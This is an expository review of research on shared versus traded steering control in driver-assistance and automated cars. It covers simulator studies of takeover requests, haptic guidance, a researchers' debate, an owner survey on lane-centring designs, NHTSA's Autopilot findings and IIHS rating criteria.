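At the end of the haptic and automated drives, the researchers made the software lose the car in front by feeding it a false gap of 1,000 m. In the haptic drives, this only made the accelerator pedal easier to press. The automated car accelerated towards its limit of 7 m/s (25 km/h), much as cruise control can speed up towards a stopped car when the car ahead changes lanes. It had been following at about 4 m/s with a gap of 6.5 m. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, that gap would close in little more than 2 seconds.

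Five of the 24 drivers collided in the automated car, and none did with the haptic pedal. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074), because only those five drivers had different outcomes in the two drives. The smallest gap to the car in front gives stronger evidence, because all 24 drivers contribute to the comparison. It was larger with the haptic pedal (*p* < 0.0001).

The result is consistent with the zero under Active Safety. A driver with the haptic pedal was already controlling the speed, and a failure that only softens the pedal has no effect unless the driver presses it further. A missed crate is harder to handle with shared steering, because the motor keeps holding the lane. Koerten and colleagues also tested low speeds on a small ring, and each driver experienced the same failure twice, so the second may have been less surprising.

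The safety came with worse performance. By the end of the drive, the jam had not cleared for 9 of the 24 drivers with ordinary pedals, for 2 with the haptic pedal and for none with full automation. Only full automation let more cars through per minute.

### Guidance that stops before a bend

Supporters of shared control often cite a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and others. As *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes it, the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering kept the car in its lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation drove off the road.

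Drivers can also come to depend on shared control, as an earlier lane-keeping experiment that de Winter and colleagues cite showed. In a simulator, 32 people steered a car that held its speed at 100 km/h on a road 3.6 m wide. They drove once without help and once with each of four kinds of steering guidance. Two kinds pulled on the wheel only when the car was heading more than 0.5 m off centre. The other two guided continuously, one twice as strongly as the other.

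Towards the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without warning, 1.5 seconds before a bend. The researchers had told the drivers only that it was not fully reliable and might shut down. They then compared this bend with a similar one earlier in the drive:

| Largest distance from lane centre | Guidance on | After the silent shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance at any time | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
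| Only beyond 0.5 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Only beyond 0.5 m, then back to the centre | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The order almost completely reversed when the guidance stopped. Drivers with the strongest guidance, who had kept closest to the centre, now strayed furthest from it. In a 3.6 m lane, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so the average driver stayed in lane, though the spread between drivers suggests that a few may have touched the line. The effect was brief. People who had been pushing against the continuous guidance tended to veer towards the inside of the bend just after the shutdown, as the earlier calculation for a motor that stops applying torque would predict.

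The experiment does not contradict the 2008 result, because it compared kinds of shared control with each other and with manual steering, and no driver supervised with hands off the wheel. It also tested a motor that stopped, whereas a motor that has missed a crate keeps pulling. Still, it suggests that a shared system strong enough to do most of the steering brings back some of the dependence that sharing is meant to prevent. Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack hypothesis, because a taller tree falls harder.

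### The Delft debate

Abbink and de Winter, two of the most active researchers in the field, interpret this evidence in opposite ways. For about ten years, they debated shared and traded control in their human factors lectures, with Petermeijer weighing the arguments afterwards. They published the debate in 2022. De Winter had also worked with Abbink on the paper that set out the case for shared control as a hypothesis.

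De Winter and colleagues list six pitfalls of supervising automation: drivers can lose track of the situation or of what the automation is doing, lose skill, have too little to do and then suddenly too much, change their behavior in ways that cancel part of the safety gain, rely on the system when they should not, or refuse to use it when they should.

Abbink argues that these problems come from trading control, not from automation as such. The same software can steer while the driver watches or guide the wheel while the driver steers. Airlines manage with traded control because they select and train pilots, work in pairs with strict procedures, and usually have far more time to respond. De Winter replies that traded control keeps improving, and points to Waymo's driverless cars and a Mercedes-Benz system that lets drivers look away on some motorways. He writes that serious crashes are rare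 and that investigators study them so that engineers can remove the faults. But engineers can only remove faults that investigators learn about, and the crash reports described earlier leave out cases in which the driver swerved in time.

Abbink says that drivers who share control and constantly feel the automation's forces learn its limits and respond to failures with fast reflexes. De Winter objects that the forces can be too weak to feel when the driver follows the planned path closely or grips the wheel lightly. The driver may then not know whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, for example, needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings. De Winter also asks how often a sensor fails completely just before a bend, as in the 2008 experiment.

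Petermeijer finds Abbink's claim plausible but sees little evidence for it. He thinks long use could produce a driver who is physically engaged but not paying attention. The Volvo track test supports his doubt, since people who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not. The NTSB's reports answer De Winter's question about the bend. Automation can miss a crate or a stopped car even when no sensor has failed.

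De Winter calls the gains from haptic guidance in ordinary driving small. On a narrow road, drivers averaged 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with guidance and 8.7 cm without it. Automatic steering keeps to the lane better than people do, so he sees no reason to involve them. Abbink replies that sharing control is mainly meant to keep the driver ready for the automation's mistakes, so a small gain in ordinary driving is acceptable.

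**Driver acceptance.** De Winter expects conflict when the driver and the software disagree about a lane change. He cites a study of commercially available cars in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, and one explanation was discomfort. A driver who switches the system off gets no benefit from it. Abbink hopes that the software can learn from the driver's corrections and adjust its path, as some of the planners described earlier do. De Winter answers that software will never predict drivers' intentions perfectly.

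Petermeijer adds that traded control also annoys drivers. He and others compared traded and shared control on a test track, using the same steering software and a target path that passed very close to a parked car. Drivers under traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers under shared control could correct the path without switching it off, but felt the wheel push back. Drivers preferred shared control. This is the closest real-car test of the crate problem mentioned in the debate, though steering close to a parked car is a milder error than steering into it.

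In one simulator study, people drove faster with shared steering, averaging 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7 km/h without it. At the higher speed, a car needs about 15% more distance to brake. Abbink accepts that drivers speed up but expects designers to be able to prevent it. In the simulator study, reducing the guidance above a certain speed prevented this. De Winter would use a speed limiter, which is a form of traded control.

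Abbink expects drivers who keep steering to keep their skill. De Winter cites research on learning movements in which physical guidance did not help people learn and may have hindered them. He considers it speculative to claim that shared control causes less skill loss than traded control, and suggests that shared control could cause more.

De Winter uses the Michigan emergency-steering results to argue that keeping the driver involved leads to more deaths. He considers a system that acts correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, the disconnected version would have 10 collisions, the stiff motor 55 and the soft motor 228. He adds that full automation would still do best if it were right only 75% of the time. That is correct, but the margin would be small, with 250 collisions against 254 for the stiff motor and 264 for the soft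 motor.

Abbink would leave automatic emergency braking and steering out of the comparison because they act only at the last moment, beyond human ability, and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter says this redefines traded control to exclude its successes.

The calculation doesn't transfer well to missed obstacles because it uses the failures in which the system swerved into traffic, whereas a missed crate corresponds to those in which it stayed idle. With the idle collision rates, the disconnected version does best only while the automation misses fewer than about 16% of obstacles. Above that, the stiff motor does better. At 25%, the disconnected version has about 188 collisions, the stiff motor 160 and the soft one 232. Each idle rate comes from eight people, so the crossover point could be far from 16%. Wherever it is, real systems may well miss a smaller share of obstacles,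 which would favour de Winter.

His treatment of the swerves into traffic is a more serious problem. They happened on an empty road, so their number depends on how far people drive, not on how many emergencies they meet. In the hypothetical example of needless braking, a detector with its threshold at 3 reacted needlessly 135 times for every 10 real obstacles. If a steering system swerved needlessly that often, drivers who could not override it would be much worse off than the 1% figure suggests.

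Abbink thinks traded control is the best solution once a system is reliable enough for its manufacturer to take responsibility while it is on. Until then, he wants drivers who are held responsible to share control. De Winter answers that society should hand control to automation wherever the technology allows it, because human error causes most of the world's 1.35 million road deaths a year. Petermeijer objects to that use of the statistic because the law makes drivers responsible for their cars, so a car that works as designed can hardly be blamed.

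Petermeijer proposes to settle the dispute between traded and shared control by how complex the driving environment is. On simple roads such as motorways, traded control is better because automation outperforms people and can request a takeover early. In moderately complex surroundings, where the automation's limits are poorly defined and it may fail at any moment, shared control is better because the driver can correct it at once. In the most complex traffic, the driver has to steer alone. Petermeijer notes that the curves he draws to illustrate this are hypothetical.

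This scheme does not suit missed obstacles well. Both fatal Ford crashes happened on motorways, where Petermeijer assigns traded control. The roads were simple, but the cars gave their drivers no usable warning of a stopped car in the lane. His condition is that drivers should be unlikely to have to take control in a safety-critical situation, with safeguards such as a car that can bring itself to safety. A car that does not slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph does not meet that condition, even on a simple road.

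## How control passes to the driver and back

Petermeijer's argument for traded control on motorways relies on early takeover requests. Most research on transferring control deals with limits that the car can identify, such as the end of an approved stretch of road or a detected obstacle that it cannot safely avoid.

### The time budget

The time budget of a takeover request is the time from the request until the car would reach the obstacle or other limit. A budget of 8 seconds at 110 km/h requires the car to identify the problem from 244 m away. The Mach-E's software logs vehicles up to 150 m ahead, which at that speed would allow 4.9 seconds. The car can lengthen the budget by braking as it issues the request. If the limit is a motorway exit, the car can identify it from a map minutes ahead.

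Researchers have mostly tested short time budgets. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, cite a review of 25 papers in which the most common budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. They also report that drivers under no time pressure average 4.5 to 6 seconds to take over, with individual times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of that spread comes from how researchers define the end of a takeover, since one stops timing when the driver presses a button and another when the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees.

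*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) summarises a large meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019). Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes, and when they had been through a takeover before. According to the summary, drivers also responded faster to visual alerts, which seems to conflict with an experiment cited by Li and colleagues in which sound worked faster than a visual prompt. A second meta-analysis also looked at how well people drove after taking over, and found that they did better with plenty of time, no traffic and some training.

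Drivers respond faster when they have less time to take over, so a study that measures only response time can make a late request look like a good one. Gold and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds and found that drivers reacted faster but drove worse with the shorter one.

A rough calculation shows what a shorter budget costs. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues with budgets of 3, 4 and 5 seconds, drivers with no other task reacted within 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. Subtracting those times from the budget leaves the time for the swerve, and the swerve formula from the opening example gives the sideways acceleration needed to move 3 m:

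| Time budget | Driver who reacts in 0.8 s | Driver who reacts in 1.8 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 0.7 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| 4 s | 1.2 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3 s | 2.5 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |

The slower driver hardly has to hurry with 5 seconds, but needs nearly all the grip of dry asphalt with 3 seconds.

Li and colleagues tested takeover time budgets of 3 and 5 seconds in light and heavy traffic. Their 40 drivers, aged 22 to 37, sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 88 km/h until a voice said "Danger, take over". A vehicle stood diagonally across two of the five lanes. Drivers pressed a button to take over, steered round the vehicle, returned to their lane and switched the automation back on.

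Drivers pressed the button sooner in the more urgent scenarios and then steered more nervously. The rate at which they reversed the wheel while avoiding the vehicle averaged 8.9 with a 5-second budget and light traffic, compared with 13.8 to 14.6 in the other three combinations. The whole process, up to the return to automation, took longer in the more urgent scenarios. The researchers ended the run and deleted the data whenever a driver crashed, so these figures cover only successful takeovers and probably understate the effect of a short budget.

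### Eight seconds to get past a stopped car

Schnebelen and colleagues gave drivers more time to take over but a harder decision to make. In their simulator, a Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h while the driver read a text on a side screen. After about 6 minutes, the text stopped. Two seconds later, the vehicle ahead moved to the left lane and revealed a stationary one, and the car issued a takeover request 8 seconds before it would have reached the stationary vehicle. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left lane, and by 3 seconds after the request the nearer one had entered the driver's blind spot.

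Drivers could move between the two cars, let both pass and then pull out, or stop. In the earlier study from which the researchers adapted the scenario, 59% of the drivers hit another vehicle. A driver who did nothing for 3 seconds could still stop by braking at about 3 m/s², well under half of what dry asphalt allows, so lack of time alone cannot explain the crashes. Drivers also had to work out again what the traffic around them was doing, and many got it wrong.

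In the 2025 study, 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 also took a battery of mental tests to find out which drivers succeed. The best statistical model linked success most strongly to spatial working memory, then to hand-eye coordination and annual mileage. Drivers who were better at suppressing distractions did worse, possibly because they had concentrated too hard on the reading. The model predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of drivers. If the split was close to the earlier 59 to 41, guessing "crash" every time would have been right for about 59%, so the tests improve prediction somewhat but would be a poor basis for deciding who may use such a car.

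Schnebelen and colleagues also cite work by Zeeb and others in which a distracting task did not delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel but made their driving worse afterwards. This fits the high-trust Volvo drivers, who took only about a tenth of a second to move their hands.

### Thirty seconds after a nap

Drivers of Level 3 cars are not allowed to sleep, but some will anyway, and future cars might allow it. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) had 24 people who had slept about 4 hours the night before nap in a simulator for 20, 40 or 60 minutes during automated drives. The takeover request raised the reclined seat, sounded a tone and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. If the driver had not pressed a button by then, the car stopped. The road was straight and empty.

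The stage of sleep that the request interrupted mattered more than the length of the nap, which made little difference. Drivers woken from light sleep (stage N1) were clearly slower to take over than drivers who were already awake. Drivers woken from the deeper stages, N2 and N3, pressed the button reasonably promptly, with a smaller delay that was not statistically reliable, but they made more errors once they were driving.

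Brain recordings after waking from N2 or N3 still showed the slow waves of sleep, while heart rate was up. Tomzig and colleagues call this the arousal paradox and suspect that the heart was responding to the stress of having to act at once. They conclude that cars should avoid waking people from N2 or N3, or give them time to recover. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. A car at 110 km/h travels 917 m in just 30 seconds, so it can allow recovery time that long only if it knows of a limit far in advance or can slow down or stop by itself.

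Even drivers who stayed awake need time to recover after they take over. Pauzie (2022) cites a finding by Merat and colleagues that drivers need 30 to 45 seconds to stabilise their driving.

### When no request comes

The crate in the opening example comes into view 5 seconds away, which matches the longer time budget in Li and colleagues' study. Drivers do not necessarily have the same chance, though, because every response time above starts at an alert. The driver learns from the alert that something is wrong and that the car will not deal with it. Without an alert, the driver has to work out both, as the Volvo drivers did.

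Takeover requests may even make a missing warning more dangerous. A driver who was clearly warned before every previous takeover has some reason to assume that no warning means the road is clear. None of these experiments tested this, since the request came on time in all of them.

The car detects some obstacles late. The Mach-E in Philadelphia logged a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, too late for a takeover request to help. Even a request 2 seconds before impact would leave the driver only 0.2 to 1.2 seconds to swerve, given the reaction times in the table. With so little time left, it is better for the car to brake by itself. A request might still help a driver who is already watching the obstacle and wondering whether to take over, because it would answer that question.

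### Four ways of changing control around an obstacle

Drivers in the experiments above received all the steering at once. The alternative is to reduce the motor's contribution gradually. IMT Atlantique's *Avis de soutenance de thèse* (2021), the notice of Béatrice Pano's doctoral defence, explains that this leaves the driver time to get back into the physical task of steering.

Pano's controller has an adjustable sharing level, the fraction of the steering torque that comes from the motor. *Conduite coopérative voire automatisée des véhicules roulants* (Claveau and Chevrel, 2022) compares the controller with systems already on sale. Conventional lane keeping holds the fraction constant, at 80% in Honda's case, while lane-departure assistance jumps from 0 to 100% when the car nears the line. Pano's design includes a driver model, as the E-copilot does, and penalises opposing torques. It calculates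 a separate set of gains for each sharing level, so the level can change smoothly between fully automatic and fully manual.

Pano and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars*, tested the controller with real drivers in a simulator, on bends and on straights. Claveau and Chevrel put the number of participants at 17. The experiment compared four ways of getting past an obstacle:

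| Profile | What happened to the steering | What started the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual, then back | Automatic to shared, then to automatic again once the car had passed the obstacle | Apparently a programmed transition |
| Gradual to manual | Automatic fading to manual | Apparently a programmed transition |
| Abrupt | Automatic to manual in one step | Apparently a programmed transition |
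| Override | Automation on until the driver overpowered it | The driver's steering |

The driver's and motor's torques followed the intended sharing level, so the controller worked as designed. Gradual transitions had advantages over both the abrupt switch and the override, in steering performance and in the drivers' own ratings. The thesis notice describes the benefit of a gradual transition as clear. With 17 people and four profiles, the study provides good evidence about the direction of the effect but much weaker evidence about crashes, because they are rarer than untidy steering.

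Only the override fits the case where the car has missed the obstacle. The other profiles need something other than the driver's hands to start the change in time, and returning to automatic steering "once the obstacle is passed" requires knowing where the obstacle is. An experimenter can program the timing into a simulator, but a car that has not detected the crate has no basis for timing the transition. On this reading, the driver is left with the override, which was one of the methods that did worse.

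The driver's torque could start the fade instead. At 0.75 seconds into the swerve worked through earlier, the motor pulled to the right with 3.2 Nm and the driver had to supply 5.7 Nm to the left. With the motor faded to half strength, the driver would need 4.1 Nm, and with the motor off, 2.5 Nm. But a fade that begins only when the driver pushes has to finish within a second or so to be useful, and a fade that short is close to an abrupt switch. These four profiles don't show how quickly the motor can fade out before drivers start to overshoot.

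Maggi (2022) compared transitions begun by the system with those begun by the driver in two simulator experiments with varying levels of steering assistance. His thesis, *Safe and seamless transfer of control authority*, concentrates on non-critical transitions, so it is more relevant to leaving a motorway than to avoiding an obstacle.

### Steering help after the request

Once the car knows about the obstacle, its steering motor can also help the driver steer around it. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, put 23 people in a simulated Level 3 car at 80 km/h. The car issued a takeover request at the moment a pile of boxes fell onto the road 100 m ahead, 4.5 seconds before it would reach them. Until then, the drivers had been doing nothing, naming the colours of printed words on a phone (a visual task), picking screws out of a bag of small balls (manual),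 or typing a text backwards (both). In half the drives, the motor then pulled the wheel like a spring towards the angle needed to avoid the boxes.

| Task before the request | Crashes without guidance | Crashes with guidance | First steering without guidance | First steering with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 | 0.91 s | 1.00 s |
| Visual | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 | 1.36 s | 1.09 s |
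| Manual | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 | 1.23 s | 1.22 s |
| Visual and manual | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 1.23 s | 1.37 s |

Guidance cut crashes from 68 in 92 drives to 28. The reduction was statistically reliable for each of the three tasks, but not for drivers who had been doing nothing. According to Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, the drivers who had been doing nothing reacted quickly and overrode the guidance. These drivers are also the most similar to Level 2 drivers.

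The paper concludes that guidance shortens reaction time, but the table hardly supports this. Reaction times with and without guidance differed significantly only for the visual task (*p* = 0.036), and that difference would not remain significant after a correction for testing four tasks. The measurement is also doubtful, because the clock stopped when the wheel had turned 2 degrees, and the motor could do some of the turning when guidance was on.

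Late steering does not explain the crashes. Even after the visual task, unaided drivers first turned the wheel about 3.1 seconds before they would have reached the boxes. Moving across one 3.5 m lane in that time takes a lateral acceleration of only 1.5 m/s², yet most of them hit the boxes. The first 2 degrees of steering may have come only from drivers putting their hands on the wheel, and they had driven just one practice lap. Guidance seems to have helped mainly by improving the swerve itself. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues made the scene critical on purpose and expected many crashes, so the crash rates are weak evidence about real roads.

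Drivers who are already steering have less to gain. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration and other haptic cues for drivers busy with another task, cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which obstacles were 1.4 seconds away. Drivers hit 21.2% of them when steering by hand and 15.2% with haptic shared control.

None of this help is available when the software has missed an obstacle, because the motor then has no target angle that would steer the car around it.

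### Asking the driver for a judgement

Sometimes the car detects an object but cannot interpret it. When it finds a stationary vehicle in its lane on a country road, for example, it cannot tell whether the vehicle has broken down, crashed or stopped for a moment. A person can see that at a glance. Walch, Sieber and colleagues, in *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016), propose that the car ask the driver and use the answer to continue without handing over the steering.

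In one scheme, the car explains the problem and then offers options such as turning off before the obstacle or overtaking it. If the driver chooses one, the car carries it out. If the driver declines or does not respond, the car issues an ordinary takeover request, and if the driver does not respond to that either, the car stops.

Thirty-two people, mostly students, tried this in a simulator while watching film trailers. Each encountered a broken-down car 12 times on a rural road. At 200 m before the obstacle, the automated car displayed "Caution! Unidentified obstacle!" and slowed from 80 to 40 km/h, which left the driver 18 seconds to respond. Four seconds later, it presented the options on a touch screen and by speech.

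Drivers accepted an option in 238 of the 256 cases (93%) where the options were feasible. (The paper prints 92.61%, which is 238 divided by 257.) In the other 128 cases, a no-entry sign made every option illegal, so the correct response was to take over. Ten drivers accepted an illegal option, in a total of 19 cases, and three of them had misunderstood the sign. Of the 32 drivers, 26 said they preferred choosing an option to driving round the obstacle themselves. Walch and colleagues note that the scenes were not critical and were repeated, and that drivers might come to rely on the system too much over time.

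Drivers answered slowly, with a median of 10.4 seconds by touch and 11.9 seconds by voice. Including the 4-second explanation, they had used 14 to 16 of their 18 seconds. This was safe at 40 km/h because the car would stop behind the obstacle if nobody replied. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the same delay would be dangerous, since a car that detects something 150 m ahead reaches it in 6 seconds. On a motorway, the car would have to brake hard while asking, or ask a question simple enough to answer with one thumb.

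Asking the driver could still help with doubtful detections, which a car now has to either brake for or ignore. In the earlier invented example, a car that braked only for scores above 4 missed 8.4 of 10 real obstacles. If it also asked the driver about everything scoring between 2 and 4, it would bring 6.8 of the missed obstacles to the driver's attention, but it would also ask about 2,270 needless questions in 100,000 km, or one every 44 km. A driver who has answered "nothing there" three hundred times in a row is unlikely to look carefully the next time. The car also cannot ask about the crate if the crate produces no score at all.

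### Giving control back

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, drivers turned the automation back on after the swerve by pressing a button as soon as they were back in their lane. Drivers know where the obstacle was, so if they press the button after passing it, the automation cannot return too early. Until then, the driver steers alone, which is dangerous only if the driver thinks the automation is on.

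Soualmi and colleagues' design does not require this step. The drawback is that the driver hands control back just by relaxing, whether or not the car has passed the obstacle.

Whether the driver lets go too early depends on the obstacle. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s has moved 3 m to the left, and the automation steers it back in a smooth curve over the 3 seconds after the driver lets go. The car is 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long. The crate is 1 m square, the lorry is 2.5 m wide and 16.5 m long, and each is in the middle of the lane.

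| When the driver lets go | Smallest gap to the crate | Smallest gap to a stopped lorry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the car's front draws level with it | 1.6 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.5 s earlier | 1.4 m | Hits it |
| 1 s earlier | 0.6 m | Hits it |
| 1.5 s earlier | Hits it | Hits it |

Drivers who react early are most at risk, because someone who spots the lorry in good time and finishes the swerve a second before reaching it then drives straight for a moment, when relaxing the arms feels natural. Plain lane centring would be harsher than this smooth return, since in the earlier example it moved the car back 1 m within about a second.

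A car that has detected the obstacle can avoid these problems by waiting until it has passed the obstacle, as in Pano's gradual-and-back profile. If the car has missed the obstacle, its only information is that the driver left the lane at a certain point. The software could still use this by treating the old lane as possibly unsafe for the next 5 seconds or so of travel and staying in the new lane until the driver steers back, which is the best available sign that the obstacle is behind. The path-shifting planner in *A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* does part of this, but only for swerves within the lane.

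A car that stays in the new lane may remain in the overtaking lane longer than the driver wants, but this is a less serious error than steering into the side of a lorry.

A system that switches off completely when the driver overrides it won't take back control too early on its own, but Nakade and colleagues suspect that this kind of cutout contributes to drivers misusing the assistance or turning it off. It also means more handovers, each of which needs a driver who is fit to supervise again. If the 30 to 45 seconds that Pauzie cites also apply after an emergency swerve, a driver who turns the system back on at once will be supervising it before having settled down. There may also be more obstacles ahead. In Philadelphia, a second stopped car and at least one person on foot were in the same stretch of lane, and a car that has just failed to detect one obstacle could easily fail to detect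 the next.

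## What production cars do when the driver steers, and what rules and tests require

The manufacturer decides what a production car's steering motor does when the driver turns the wheel. Lane centring may stay on, stop and later resume by itself, or switch off until the driver turns it on again. Many drivers are wrong about which of these their car does.

### Three designs

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US car insurers fund, tried one gentle manoeuvre on systems from four makers. With lane centring on, the driver moved the car from one side of its lane to the other. The results appear in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024):

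| System | While the driver steers within the lane | After the driver stops steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford BlueCruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on and lets the driver choose the position | Goes on steering |
| General Motors (GM) Super Cruise | Stops | Resumes by itself, sometimes after a delay, but only once the driver has brought the car back to the centre of the lane |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops | Stays off until the driver switches it on again |

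The Ford and Nissan design is called cooperative steering. The table describes cars from 2023 and early 2024. Manufacturers can change steering behaviour with a software update, so a 2026 car with the same system name may behave differently.

In all four cars, pressing the accelerator suspended the system until the driver released the pedal, and pressing the brake switched it off completely. Braking before a swerve would therefore have removed the motor's resistance, as in the ABV car.

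When the driver only steers, nobody is steering a car on Autopilot if the driver relaxes after the swerve. A cooperative system may resist the swerve and then steer back towards the crate. Super Cruise would not steer back by itself, because it waits for the driver to centre the car first, but until then the driver has to know that the automated steering is off.

Cooperative systems also differ in how hard they resist. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that some stay on but push back so strongly that owners complain of the car "fighting" them. Some makers have the motor resist strongly at first, then ease off quickly as the driver keeps turning. In the worked swerve, that would take effort from the driver in the first fraction of a second but remove most of the 6 Nm pull beside the crate.

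### What owners think their cars do

Mueller and Montgomery's paper reports an online IIHS survey of 1,260 American owners, run from August 2023 to March 2024. It covered 316 owners each of Tesla and GM cars and 314 each of Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars. All of them drove at least once a week and used the system at least sometimes. They also had to find three pieces of information on a picture of their maker's instrument display, such as whether the car had detected a vehicle ahead. That test screened out 1,491 people.

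The owners watched a video of the lane manoeuvre and then said how their own system would respond. In all four groups, most said it would stay on, and only a small minority said it would switch off completely. Most Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong, even though they used the systems regularly.

Many owners also misunderstood whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel. The Tesla and Nissan systems in the survey required it, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. The Ford and GM systems allowed hands-free driving on some roads, but 46% of Ford owners and 59% of GM owners thought their systems were not designed for long periods of hands-free driving.

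Few owners wanted to share the steering. In each group, 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle things by itself, and 13% to 18% preferred to be involved. This is a problem for designs that rely on drivers choosing to keep a light hand on the wheel.

A Tesla owner who wrongly believes that lane centring is still on after a swerve may let go of the wheel.

### Would they hold the wheel?

The survey then tested whether the design affects what drivers are willing to do. Each owner watched three motorway videos filmed from a car of the same make as their own, with the system on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup and trailer whose wheels were touching the line between the lanes. In the third, the pickup and trailer first swung in and out of their lane several times.

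After each video, the owners said how many hands they would have on the wheel. These are the shares who answered "none":

| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Pickup on the line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Pickup weaving | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often each person usually drove hands-free. Ford and Nissan owners, whose systems are cooperative, were 40% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the steady pickup (95% interval 9% to 61%), and 48% less likely with the weaving one (22% to 67%). The two groups did not differ reliably on the clear road.

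Those percentages describe a small share of respondents. For the weaving pickup, the raw figures are roughly 10% versus 5%. In both pickup scenes, at least 89% of every group said they would have a hand on the wheel.

After adjusting for what each person would do without the system, owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely than other owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane on the clear road, 26% more likely beside the steady pickup and 29% more likely beside the weaving one. With the system on, 44% of Ford owners and 41% of Nissan owners said they would steer away from the weaving pickup, compared with 33% of both Tesla and GM owners. Without any system, between 43% and 54% of owners in each group would do so, so all but the Ford owners expected to steer less with the automation on.

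The owners reported what they would do, and people answering a survey on a screen are calmer than people driving beside a weaving trailer. They had also chosen their cars, and someone who likes to steer may prefer a Ford for reasons unrelated to its lane centring. Adjusting for usual habits removes only part of that difference. The design comparison is between two pairs of makers, so anything else that Ford and Nissan have in common could produce the same result.

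The cause of the difference is also unsettled. Owners' beliefs cannot explain it, since most owners in every group believed that their system was cooperative. Mueller suggests that the design influences drivers without their noticing, because repeatedly switching a system back on is a nuisance. That explanation fits Tesla better than GM, whose system can resume by itself, yet Tesla and GM owners gave similar answers.

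The survey is also limited as evidence on the crate problem because its hazard was easy to interpret. The pickup was plainly visible in the next lane, and the sensible response was to move half a metre away from it. The survey did not cover leaving the lane or how hard the wheel resisted. It supports the modest claim that drivers may be more willing to steer if they can do so without losing the assistance.

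### What US investigators found in Autopilot

NHTSA criticised the same feature of Tesla's design after investigating crashes. It opened the investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using the system hit emergency vehicles that had stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reported that Autopilot, unlike the other Level 2 systems it had tested, resisted drivers who tried to steer by hand and then switched its steering off. The other systems paused lane centring and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

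Its crash review included 211 cases in which the front of a Tesla hit another vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automated steering. The survey gives reason to expect such crashes, since most of the Tesla owners surveyed did not know that steering switches the system off. The counts do not give a crash rate or show how many of those drivers were trying to avoid something.

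Tesla had already recalled about 2 million US cars in December 2023, with a software update that added alerts and checks on the driver's attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse some of the changes. The recall dealt mainly with inattention. More alerts do not help drivers who are watching the road but swerve late, because they need the wheel to yield to their steering.

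### How IIHS scores cooperative steering

IIHS rates Level 2 systems on their safeguards, the features that keep drivers attentive and ready to act. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) includes cooperative steering as one of seven categories. IIHS argues that a system that switches off whenever the driver adjusts the wheel may discourage drivers from steering at all.

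The test takes place on a straight road with clear markings, at the speed limit or at 72 km/h on a test track. The driver steers gently until the wheels on one side are within 30 cm of the line, stays there for at least 5 seconds and then lets go. The worst of three runs counts:

| Rating | What lane centring does | Penalty points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Stays on throughout | 0 |
| Acceptable | Pauses, resumes within 3 seconds and clearly tells the driver | 3 |
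| Marginal | Pauses and resumes within 3 seconds, without clearly telling the driver | 6 |
| Poor | Switches off until the driver turns it on again | 10 |

IIHS adds up the penalties from all seven categories, and a system needs 9 points or fewer for a good overall rating. The 10 points for switching off therefore rule out that rating, even for an otherwise perfect system. Other penalties are larger, with 30 points for poor results in driver monitoring and 50 for poor results in safety features.

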